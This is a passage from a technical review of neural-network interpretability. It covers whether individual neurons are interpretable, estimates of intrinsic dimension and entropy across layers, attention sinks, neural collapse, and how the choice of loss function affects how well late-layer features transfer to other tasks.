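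His rival explanation for neurons that seem to have several functions is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with a narrow function during training and extends it to similar cases, then to cases similar to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination arbitrary.

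If superposition is right, a network with too few neurons should pack unrelated things together, whereas if Cammarata is right, its neurons should cover broader versions of the same things. He trained versions of the new InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range in size, and the results matched his prediction. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had many neurons for specific kinds. In a more extreme test, 高 reports, the team cut the second block from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable, and one covered curves and rings, replacing ten separate curve detectors. However, the second block is an early one, where even *Zoom In* found clean neurons. A network cut this severely may also fail to learn most features, in which case the test would reveal little about how it would store them.

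Recursive generalization also has a weakness, which is that enough small steps can link almost any two concepts. 高 illustrates the theory with a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli, by way of other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. Knowing this history would help explain the neuron, but few people would say it has a single function. 高 notes that the essay calls a network "clean" if it has a coherent organisation that people can read, even if some neurons do more than one thing. Some of the disagreement with critics comes from this looser definition.

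Experiments with outside participants are less favourable to neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (Colin and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily people could interpret an image network's neurons and directions from learned dictionaries. Participants found the dictionary directions easier to interpret, and the advantage was greater in deeper layers. This is the clearest evidence that depth makes individual neurons harder for people to interpret, at least with the displays used in the study. However, an architecture that caused problems in the network's late layers would produce the same result, so depth may not be the cause. Cammarata's team found that dictionary features responded to a broader range of inputs than the original neurons, according to 高. Participants with no stake in the answer seem the better judges of what people can interpret. Repeating their tests on the retrained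 InceptionV1 would be more informative than either result alone.

If the design did cause the mess, being close to the output can't have, because the new last layer is in the same position, serves the same 1,000 categories and was trained on the same photographs. The mess would then be specific to the original architecture, and there would be no reason to expect it in late layers generally. This would also fit the older results from AlexNet, whose neurons became easier to describe over the first five layers.

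### Language models, where early neurons looked messier

Current language models use a slightly more complicated neuron than image networks do. Each one computes two weighted sums of the vector $x$ that its layer reads and multiplies them:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The first factor is a gate, which is close to zero when $g \cdot x$ is very negative and close to $g \cdot x$ when $g \cdot x$ is large and positive. The second factor can have either sign, so the activation $a$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds $a$ times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often describe them separately because different text can trigger each one.

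Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) provide the best early evidence on how neurons differ by layer in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They tested seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters for more than 100 features, such as the language of a text or whether a word is part of a fixed phrase. They used linear probes limited to $k$ of a layer's neurons. If a probe with $k = 1$ does nearly as well as one with many neurons, a single neuron carries most of the information. If accuracy keeps rising as $k$ grows, the feature is spread across multiple neurons.

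In the early layers, many features depended on combinations of neurons. For example, no single neuron reliably detected a phrase like "social security", but a handful of them together did, and each of these also responded to unrelated phrases. The middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one broad property of the context, such as whether the text is in French. InceptionV1 showed the reverse pattern, with the neurons that responded to unrelated things in its later layers. The early layers here probably relied on superposition because they have to recognise an enormous number of word combinations, most of which never occur together, and superposition is useful under those conditions. The evidence for the dedicated neurons is somewhat weaker than it looks, since a neuron that detects French very well in one set of texts can also respond to something else that those texts don't contain.

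Other results from 2023 were less encouraging. Cammarata recalls that in *Towards Monosemanticity* the median neuron of the small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project he started at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another, and found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

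His new estimates are very different. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata warns against reading much into the exact numbers, which depend, for instance, on whether weak activations count. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one auditor might call a second job and another might not. He also says the share varies with depth, so some layers could be well below the 90 percent average for the whole model.

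### Testing descriptions by prediction

A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do on new text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested descriptions this way on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feedforward part of such a model is made up of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

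They first tested how many neurons matter at any one moment. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This helps explain the discouraging results of earlier years, because most of the effort of explaining a neuron's full range of activity goes into activations that the model hardly uses.

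Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado that was occasionally used for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Using the description, a second model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. This was an easy test because the comparison passages were random, and a passage about Denver, for example, is easy to tell from a random one. A harder test was to remove a neuron and replace its strong activations, token by token, with values predicted from the description. This recovered 73 percent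 of the damage that could be repaired. The agents also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions were plausible but wrong. These tests are much stronger evidence than the audit that neurons have describable functions. But the main figures are averages over the whole model, so they don't show whether neurons in the last layers can be described as well as those in the middle.

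*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by examining neurons' outputs. Neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

### Larger models and other objections

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examines how sparsity changes with size across 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 are dense, meaning that they use all their weights on every token. For each model, the researchers measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent.

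Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers and the smallest has 18, so the number per layer rose about sixfold. The increase was smaller in the other dense families, down to 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite.

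The study gives reason to doubt that clean neurons make a large model easy to understand, because a full account of a single prediction might involve hundreds of thousands of them. Despite its title, it doesn't show that individual neurons have several functions. A model with separate neurons for twenty kinds of car would use more of them on a sentence about traffic than a model with one car neuron, and all of them could be clean. Cammarata's results on image networks suggest roughly this pattern. inneratom-ai plan a separate test of the 90 percent claim.

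Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent comes from a test in which Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which works on every token, untouched. When its neurons are also counted, the same rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons, while a rule that ranks all the neurons together needs 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons in the experts looked unusually selective mainly because the router sends each expert similar tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

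Several well-known researchers reacted coolly to Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. In the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because knowing what individual neurons mean leaves out how they work together, which is most of what there is to understand.

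A more specific worry is about the text researchers use to test neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description of a neuron that works on ordinary web text may fail in those situations, and a neuron's second function could be the one that matters even if, as with the tornadoes, it almost never appears in the test data.

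Language models could still have superposition even if their neurons were clean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs much more compression. In GPT-2 XL, for example, about 307,000 neurons across 48 layers all write to a stream of 1,600 numbers. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference for the model to compute reliably. This division is plausible, and it matters for monitoring because most probes read the stream.

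### Clean neurons that serve one task

None of these studies measures whether a neuron would help with a different task. In the retrained InceptionV1, increasing the network's size replaced one neuron for cars with many neurons for particular kinds of car. The new neurons are at least as easy to describe as the old one, but each is probably useful for fewer other tasks.

The same can happen near the output of a language model. When Cammarata's team investigated apparent second functions of the Titanic neuron, they often found that it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The audit tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. A neuron that only predicted "boat" would be perfectly clean, but it would be specific to the next word and carry little information about the topic, the speaker's intentions or whether the sentence was true. Clean neurons still have practical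 uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that some of them detect harmful text better than a keyword search. But the share of clean neurons in a layer can't show how general the layer is. To test that in InceptionV1, researchers would need to repeat Yosinski's copying experiment on the old and new versions. The new last layer might transfer no better than the old one, even though people can now interpret nearly all of its neurons.

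## Measurements across depth, 2019 to 2026: one rise and fall, or several

Repeated cycles of general and task-specific features should be easiest to find in networks with dozens of layers, provided researchers can compute the same measure at every layer. Some measures are of performance, such as how well a linear probe does on a task the network never trained on. Others are purely geometric, describing how a layer's activations spread out in space, and need no labels. Most of the double peaks in the literature are in geometric measures, so their value as evidence depends on how geometry relates to generality.

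### Intrinsic dimension and matrix entropy

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary locally. A thread tangled in three-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the thread is enough to locate any point on it. Activations tend to vary in far fewer directions than they have entries. In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated a dimension of 19 for a ResNet's 512-number image representations. When they trained another network to compress them to 19 numbers, accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories fell only from 83.4 to 77.0 percent.

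The usual estimator uses each point's two nearest neighbours. Let $r_1$ be the distance from one activation to the nearest activation for another input, and $r_2$ the distance to the next nearest. If the points are about equally dense within each small neighbourhood, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ follows the distribution $d\,\mu^{-d-1}$, where $d$ is the dimension. The best-fitting value is

$$\hat d = \frac{1}{\text{mean of } \ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

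If the mean is 0.05, so that the second neighbour is typically about 5 percent further away than the first, the estimate is 20. If the mean is 0.5, the estimate is 2. The method works because volume grows faster with radius in higher dimensions. Increasing the radius by 5 percent adds about 10 percent to the area of a circle but 165 percent to the volume of a 20-dimensional ball, so in 20 dimensions the second neighbour is usually only slightly further away than the first.

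Matrix entropy measures how evenly a set of activations spreads over all the available directions. To compute it, researchers stack the activations as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^{T}$. Each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the activations along one direction. Dividing by their sum gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

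Four equal shares have an entropy of $\ln 4 = 1.39$. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.17. The exponential of the entropy is roughly the number of directions effectively in use, which is 4 for the equal shares and 1.2 for the unequal ones.

### One cycle in image classifiers and small language models

In 2019 Ansuini, Laio and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer in several image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The estimate rose once, in the early layers, and then fell in the later ones. At the output it was between 13 and 24 and correlated with the classifier's accuracy, as Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) recount in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*.

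A rise and fall in dimension across layers doesn't imply a rise and fall in generality. In Yosinski's copying experiments, which also used an ImageNet classifier, transfer got worse with depth. If dimension measured generality, the layers with the highest dimension should have transferred best.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, found a curve of the opposite shape in a language model. They trained the same six-layer transformer on three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in masked words as BERT does, and translating. At each layer, they estimated how much information the vector at a word's position still held about which word it was. To do this, they sorted five million vectors for the 1,000 most frequent words into 10,000 clusters and calculated how much information a vector's cluster gave about its word.

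This information declined from layer to layer in the next-word model, and more slowly in the translation model. In the masked-word model, it declined and then recovered in the top two layers. A whole layer can't regain information about the input that an earlier layer has lost, but a single position can, because attention brings it information from other positions. These estimates are unreliable for long vectors, so Voita and colleagues also checked whether the nearest neighbours of a vector for "is" were other occurrences of "is" or similar words such as "are" and "was". This check produced much the same curves.

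The dip and recovery reflect a single rise and fall in generality, because a word's identity is both a surface detail of the masked-word model's input and the output it is trained to produce. Voita and colleagues separated these two roles by replacing some words with random ones, so that the input differed from the correct answer. Information about the input then fell with depth while information about the answer rose. In between, the vectors took in context. Information about neighbouring words was greatest at layer 2, and information about the word's grammatical role faded in the upper layers. The next-word model also went through one cycle, in which information about how a word connects to earlier words built up and then gave way to information about the words to come.

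### Second peaks in larger transformers

Valeriani and colleagues found a second peak in dimension in some larger models. They studied ESM-2, a family of transformers that fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT, a family that predicts the next pixel of an image. They also measured performance on a different task by counting how many of each image's 30 nearest neighbours shared its ImageNet category, a label the models had never seen. For proteins, they counted how many of the 10 nearest neighbours had the same distant ancestor but a dissimilar sequence. The table gives these results and those of a preliminary test on the language model Llama 2, which used the positive or negative sentiment of sentences as labels.

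| Model | Dimension across depth | Share of neighbours with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, three sizes | peak of 20 to 32, long plateau at 5 to 7, final rise | about 0.8 on the plateau, 0.4 in the last hidden layer |
| Image GPT, small | one peak of about 25 | highest (0.15) at a depth of about 0.4 |
| Image GPT, medium | peak of 28, minimum of 22, lower second peak | highest (0.27) at a depth of about 0.4 |
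| Image GPT, large | peak of 32, minimum of 22, lower second peak | highest (0.35) at a depth of about 0.4 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | three peaks | highest at the first minimum, at a depth of 0.3 |

Second peaks are far from universal. ESM-2 ends with a rise that is not followed by a fall, which Valeriani and colleagues attribute to the model having to recover the missing amino acids. The smallest Image GPT has only one peak, and in an early test GPT-2 XL showed no second peak like those in the larger Image GPT models.

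In the largest Image GPT, dimension peaks twice, but the share of neighbours from the same category peaks once and falls off almost symmetrically on either side. This share is a direct measure of generality because recognising categories is a different task from predicting pixels. Valeriani and colleagues compare the model to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. On this view, the second peak in dimension mirrors the first and forms while the model turns abstract content back into pixels. The second peak also appeared later in training.

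In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five language models (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 32 layers and between 6.5 and 8 billion parameters. They took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and recorded the last token's vector at every layer. These vectors have 4,096 entries, but their estimated dimension was only in the tens. In four of the models, the dimension began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly come down by layer 20. In OPT, it rose and fell between about layers 17 and 23. When the researchers shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low throughout, so the rise depends on coherent text and not just on vocabulary.

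All five models also had another peak in dimension near the end, though only in OLMo was it as high as the main one. The researchers trained linear probes on every layer to recognise positive film reviews and toxic comments. Probe accuracy did not show the alternation that dimension alone would suggest. It levelled off during the main peak and stayed high afterwards, without dipping before the late peak. Most tests of grammar and meaning, such as detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, showed the same plateau. These fairly easy yes-or-no tasks could miss small differences between layers, but they should have revealed a real return to task-specific features.

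OLMo is a partial exception. Its accuracy on some of the tests of grammar and meaning also had a late peak, which Cheng and colleagues link to the second rise in dimension. This is the best evidence for alternation in any of these language models, but it comes from only one of the five, and the researchers did not analyse the second peaks further.

Cheng and Valeriani also disagree about where abstract information appears. In Cheng's models it becomes available while the dimension is high, whereas in Valeriani's it is richest after the dimension has fallen. Cheng and colleagues think the methods may partly explain the difference, because Valeriani's team averaged the vectors of all the tokens and judged layers by nearest neighbours instead of by trained probes. This seems plausible because a neighbour search weights every direction equally, so variation in unrelated details can obscure meaning.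 A trained probe can ignore those details. The same information could then be available to a probe at the peak in dimension but detectable by a neighbour search only after the other variation has gone.

Brain recordings give further evidence that the main peak matters. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) used language models to predict people's brain responses to language, a task very different from the one the models were trained on. The middle layers predicted the responses best, and how well a layer did corresponded closely to its intrinsic dimension. The two phases in the title are the rise and fall of a single peak.

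### Whether the estimates measure dimension

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to be wary of all these humps. Nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz functions, meaning that they never increase the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor. Such a function can't turn a line into a surface, so the true intrinsic dimension can never rise from one layer to the next, yet almost every study reports a rise in the early layers. The contradiction is starker in language models, where the true dimension is zero at every layer because a limited vocabulary allows only finitely many prompts of a given length, which makes the activations isolated points.

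Schulte and Rügamer then examined why the estimates rise in three language models. In the early layers, vectors for different prompts move apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. If a point's two nearest neighbours start at distances 1.0 and 1.2 and both distances grow by 3, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.05. The estimated dimension then rises from about 5.5 to 20.5, even if the layer has added no new features.

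The estimated dimension also depends on the relative scale of different kinds of variation. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the example of data with several dimensions, one of which is stretched enormously. With a limited sample, the nearest neighbours depend almost entirely on the stretched dimension, so the estimate is 1. A layer that undoes the stretching makes the estimate jump. Brightness may have this effect in photographs, and Valeriani and colleagues list it among the things that can distort the estimates. However, in the image networks that *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* tested on artificial data, the estimate fell steadily with depth, so a hump isn't inevitable.

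The humps are still too consistent across models to be noise. Schulte and Rügamer found that the humps closely match the curve of matrix entropy, which also rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. They conclude that the dimension estimates reflect how evenly variation spreads over directions. This evenness is a real property of a layer, and a change in it may well coincide with a change in what the layer does. But variation can spread over many directions even if they are useful only for the network's own task. Dimension is therefore at best an indirect sign of generality, and a transfer test is needed to confirm that a second peak in dimension is also a peak in generality.

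### Middle layers on 32 tasks

Skean, Arefin and colleagues ran the broadest transfer test of this kind in *Layer by Layer* (2025). They turned each layer's activations into embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole text, and tested them on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark. Ten were classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions by intent. Nine involved judging how similar two sentences are, six grouping texts by topic, four ranking search results, and three spotting duplicates.

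The models differed widely in design. Pythia and Llama 3 are transformers that, unlike BERT, process text only from left to right. The LLM2Vec models are language models that other researchers had adapted to process text in both directions and produce better embeddings. Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text much as a recurrent network does.

Skean and colleagues found that some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of dozens of layers after seeing the results will always produce some improvement over any fixed layer, so the 2 percent may be partly luck, but luck can't plausibly explain 16 percent. The result extends what Liu and colleagues found for BERT to newer models and to tasks well beyond grammar, and it fits the rise-and-fall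 pattern. Skean and colleagues describe one favourable region around the middle rather than several.

Image transformers behaved differently. Skean and colleagues probed five of them for ImageNet categories, and in four, accuracy rose all the way to the last layers. One of the four, ViT, had trained on labelled images, so the test was close to its training task. But the other three had trained without labels. BEiT and MAE had learned to fill in hidden patches of an image, and DINOv2 had also trained on unlabelled images. Only AIM, which predicts the next patch, was most accurate in its middle layers. Generality therefore does not fall in the late layers of every deep transformer.

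Skean and colleagues attribute the difference to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each element from those before it. That fits AIM and Image GPT, but it can't be the only reason middle layers do best. BERT and ESM-2 are trained to fill in missing pieces instead, and their last layers are also worse than earlier ones.

### Compression valleys

Skean and colleagues also measured matrix entropy, and in Pythia it dipped sharply in the middle layers. This looks like the opposite of the hump that Schulte and Rügamer found in the same family of models, but the two groups applied the same formula to different vectors. Skean's prompt entropy compares the tokens within one prompt, while Schulte and Rügamer compared the final tokens of 10,000 different prompts. A model can make the tokens within each prompt more alike while making different prompts easier to tell apart, so whether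 its middle layers look compressed or expanded depends on which vectors researchers compare.

*Does Representation Matter?* reports "bimodal" entropy in intermediate layers. This means that the distribution of entropy values within those layers has two modes, though the term could be misread as two peaks across depth.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the dip to a single token, a marker with no meaning of its own that many language models put at the start of every prompt. In the early layers, the marker's vector grows to thousands of times its earlier length. Suppose a prompt has four tokens whose vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another. The four shares are equal and the entropy is 1.39. If the first vector becomes ten times as long, the shares change to roughly 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the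 entropy drops to about 0.17, although the other three vectors haven't changed.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $c$ be the squared length of the first vector divided by the total squared length of the others, and let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how far the others point along the same line. Then the largest share satisfies

$$p_1 \ge \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}.$$

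In the example, $c$ is about 33 and $\alpha$ is 0, which gives 0.97. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the theoretical limit on the entropy almost equalled the measured value, so the long vector accounts for nearly all of the dip.

The same vector produces attention sinks, where many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token. Since that token contributes almost nothing to the sum, a head can use it to leave the other tokens as they are. To test the cause, the researchers deleted what the first layer's feedforward part adds to the marker in Llama 3 8B. The marker's vector then stayed about as long as the others, the entropy remained near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared.

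On this basis, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide a language model into three phases. In about the first 20 percent of the model's depth, attention mixes information from many tokens. From 20 to 85 percent, the long vector dominates and mixing nearly stops. In the last 15 percent, the vectors' lengths even out again and the model refines its prediction.

The best depth depends on the task. On the embedding benchmark, layers between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the model did 10 to 20 percent better than early or late ones. For generation, the researchers applied the model's own output step to each layer, and predictions improved all the way to the end. Perplexity fell from more than 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at full depth. Both patterns appeared on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions. Linear probes did best in the middle layers, while the model's own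 answers improved little until about halfway and then got better towards the end. Some of this contrast comes from the test, because the output step was trained to read only the last layer and may be unable to use information that earlier layers hold in another form. This can't explain why the probes' accuracy fell after the middle layers, since each layer had its own probe.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression makes the middle layers good for embeddings. The deletion experiment shows that the long vector causes the dip, but it doesn't show that the dip improves embeddings. Other results count against the idea. BERT's middle layers also outperform its last layer, even though BERT has no comparable dip. In Evo, a model trained on DNA, the effective number of directions peaks at layers 9 and 10 and collapses at layer 11. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction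 from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends layer 10, just before the collapse.

The cause of the dip also matters when counting valleys. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the very large activations appear abruptly within one layer. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that these activations build up in more than one stage in some models, including Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B. In those models, an entropy curve could fall in several steps because the activations of one meaningless token grew in several stages, even if the other tokens' features stayed equally general.

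### Two peaks in a network for retinal images

The only double peak in this literature measured directly from transfer, rather than from geometry, is in a study of retinal photographs. In *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions*, Blumer, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) used images from 68,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They trained 93 copies of the image network Inception V3, each to predict a different variable, such as age, blood pressure, height or which eye the photograph shows. They then trained linear probes on 19 layers of every network to predict each of the 93 variables, about 164,000 probes in total.

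When a probe's variable differed from the one the network was trained on, accuracy usually rose towards the middle layers and then fell. When the variables were the same, accuracy levelled off or kept rising to the last layer. Most curves therefore had a single hump, unlike those in Yosinski's experiments. This difference probably arose partly because a linear probe is a harder test for early layers than retraining is. The training task sometimes mattered surprisingly little. For example, height was easier to predict from networks trained on sex or testosterone than from the network trained on height.

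Blumer and colleagues identified the best layer for each pair of different variables and counted how often each layer was best. The counts had two peaks, one around layers 6 and 7 and another around layers 11 and 12. The researchers say they don't know why. The peaks don't obviously match changes in layer size, and they might come from correlations between the variables.

A count of how often each layer performs best can have two peaks even if generality has only one. Suppose half of the variables depend on fine texture and are easiest to read at layer 6, while the other half depend on the shape of blood vessels and are easiest to read at layer 11. The count would then have two peaks even though each variable's curve has one. The count also ignores margins, so if layers 6 to 12 perform almost equally well, tiny differences determine which one is best. The 8,556 pairs are also far from independent,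 because all the networks started from the same ImageNet weights and many of the variables are related. Layer 11 was among the three best for many of the pairs, which suggests one broad favourable region at least as much as two separate ones.

So far, a single rise and fall describes most of the transfer results better than repeated alternation does. The main exception is the image transformers that improve through the last layer. Blumer and colleagues could test for real alternation with their existing probes by averaging accuracy across variables at each layer and looking for a dip between layers 7 and 11. Among language models, good candidates for a test are OLMo, which has late peaks in accuracy, and Llama 2 70B, which has three peaks in dimension. Running Skean's 32 tasks on every layer of both would show whether generality also rises at the later peaks. Looped models, which run the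 same layers several times, might behave differently, but any cycles in them could simply come from the design.

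## Why the last layers specialise

In most of the networks discussed so far, features become less useful for other tasks near the output. The oldest explanation is that the last layer has to present the answer in a very simple form. An image classifier's output step gives category $c$ the score

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

where $h$ is the last layer's activation, $w_c$ is a list of weights for that category and $b_c$ is a constant. No other calculation remains. If the activations for dogs and wolves are so tangled that no weighted sum can separate them, the network will get them wrong, so training has to untangle the categories by the last layer.

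This explains why the last layer is good at the training task, but not why it is bad at others. ResNet-50's last activation has 2,048 numbers, and there are 1,000 categories. The probabilities depend only on differences between the category scores, which involve at most 999 directions of the activation. The remaining directions, at least 1,049 of them, could record the weather or the colour of a sofa without changing the probabilities. Something else must make this information disappear or become hard to extract.

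### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found a possible reason why the last layers specialise. They trained 480 networks of three common designs on seven image datasets, and continued training after the networks classified their training images correctly. Further training still has an effect because the usual loss for a photograph is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right category. At $p = 0.9$ the answer is already correct, but the loss is 0.105, and raising $p$ to 0.99 cuts it to 0.010. One way to raise $p$ is to push the photograph's activation further from those of the other categories.

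As training went on, the activations of all the photographs in a category converged on their average, the class mean. Measured from the overall average, the class means became equally distant and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. Each category's weights came to point along its class mean. In effect, the network now chose whichever category had the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse.

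The angle between the means follows from symmetry. Scale the $C$ centred means $m_c$ to length 1, and let $k$ be the cosine of the angle between any two. The means add up to zero because they are measured from their average, so

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_c m_c \Big\rVert^2 = C + C(C-1)\,k, \qquad k = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

With four categories, say dogs, cats, cars and lorries, $k$ is −1/3. The means point to the corners of a tetrahedron, about 109.5 degrees apart, so the dog mean is as far from the cat mean as from the lorry mean. A linear probe on this layer can still separate animals from vehicles, since a flat plane can divide the corners of a tetrahedron into any two groups. But it can't separate spaniels from terriers, because every dog produces the same activation. A probe on an earlier layer, where the activation still varies with fur length, could separate them easily.

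Real networks only approach complete collapse. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) show in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that a network's activations can collapse on its training photographs without collapsing on new ones. Some differences between spaniels and terriers would therefore survive in practice. They also found settings where more collapse on the training data accompanied worse performance on new images and on other tasks. This counts against Papyan's suggestion that collapse helps networks generalise, but it fits the idea that collapse makes the last layer less useful for other tasks.

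### Nine loss functions

If the training objective causes the specialisation, changing the objective should change how well the last layer transfers. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, using eight networks for each. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on the last hidden layer for eight other image datasets. To measure how far each network had gone towards collapse, they used an index of class separation,

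$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between activations from the same category and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs. An index of 1 would mean complete collapse. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet and on two of the other datasets.

| Loss | How it works | Class separation | ImageNet | Car models | Pets |
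|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | the usual loss, $-\ln p$ | 0.35 | 77.0 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | aims for slightly less than full confidence | 0.42 | 77.6 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid | makes a separate yes-or-no decision per category | 0.43 | 77.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Dropout | switches off random neurons in the last hidden layer | 0.46 | 77.5 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Logit normalisation | fixes the overall size of the scores | 0.52 | 77.8 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
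| Extra weight penalty | keeps the output weights small | 0.57 | 77.7 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
| Logit penalty | keeps the scores small | 0.60 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | bases the scores on angles | 0.64 | 77.9 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | compares the scores with fixed targets | 0.85 | 77.2 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

The usual loss gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet and the best transfer to nearly every other dataset. The more a loss separated the categories, the worse its features transferred. The pets dataset was an exception because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet categories, so some extra separation helped.

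These losses differ in many ways, so a test that changes only one number is more convincing. When Kornblith and colleagues raised the temperature setting in cosine softmax from 0.01 to 0.08, class separation rose from 0.24 to 0.77 and accuracy on car models fell from 62.9 to 25.7 percent. Accuracy on ImageNet, the training task, rose from 74.9 to 77.6 percent by a temperature of 0.04 and then levelled off, while the features continued to become less transferable.

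The choice of loss affected only about the last third of the network. In earlier layers, networks trained with different losses had very similar activations. This also explains why the choice hardly mattered when the researchers fine-tuned whole networks on the new datasets, since fine-tuning changes the late layers most. After fine-tuning, average accuracy was between 85.1 and 86.4 percent for all nine losses.

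The experiment is strong evidence that the objective shapes the late layers, but it doesn't show that accuracy requires specialisation. Training with squared error separated the categories most but was barely more accurate than training with the usual loss. Augmenting the data improved accuracy with little change in separation.

### The tunnel effect

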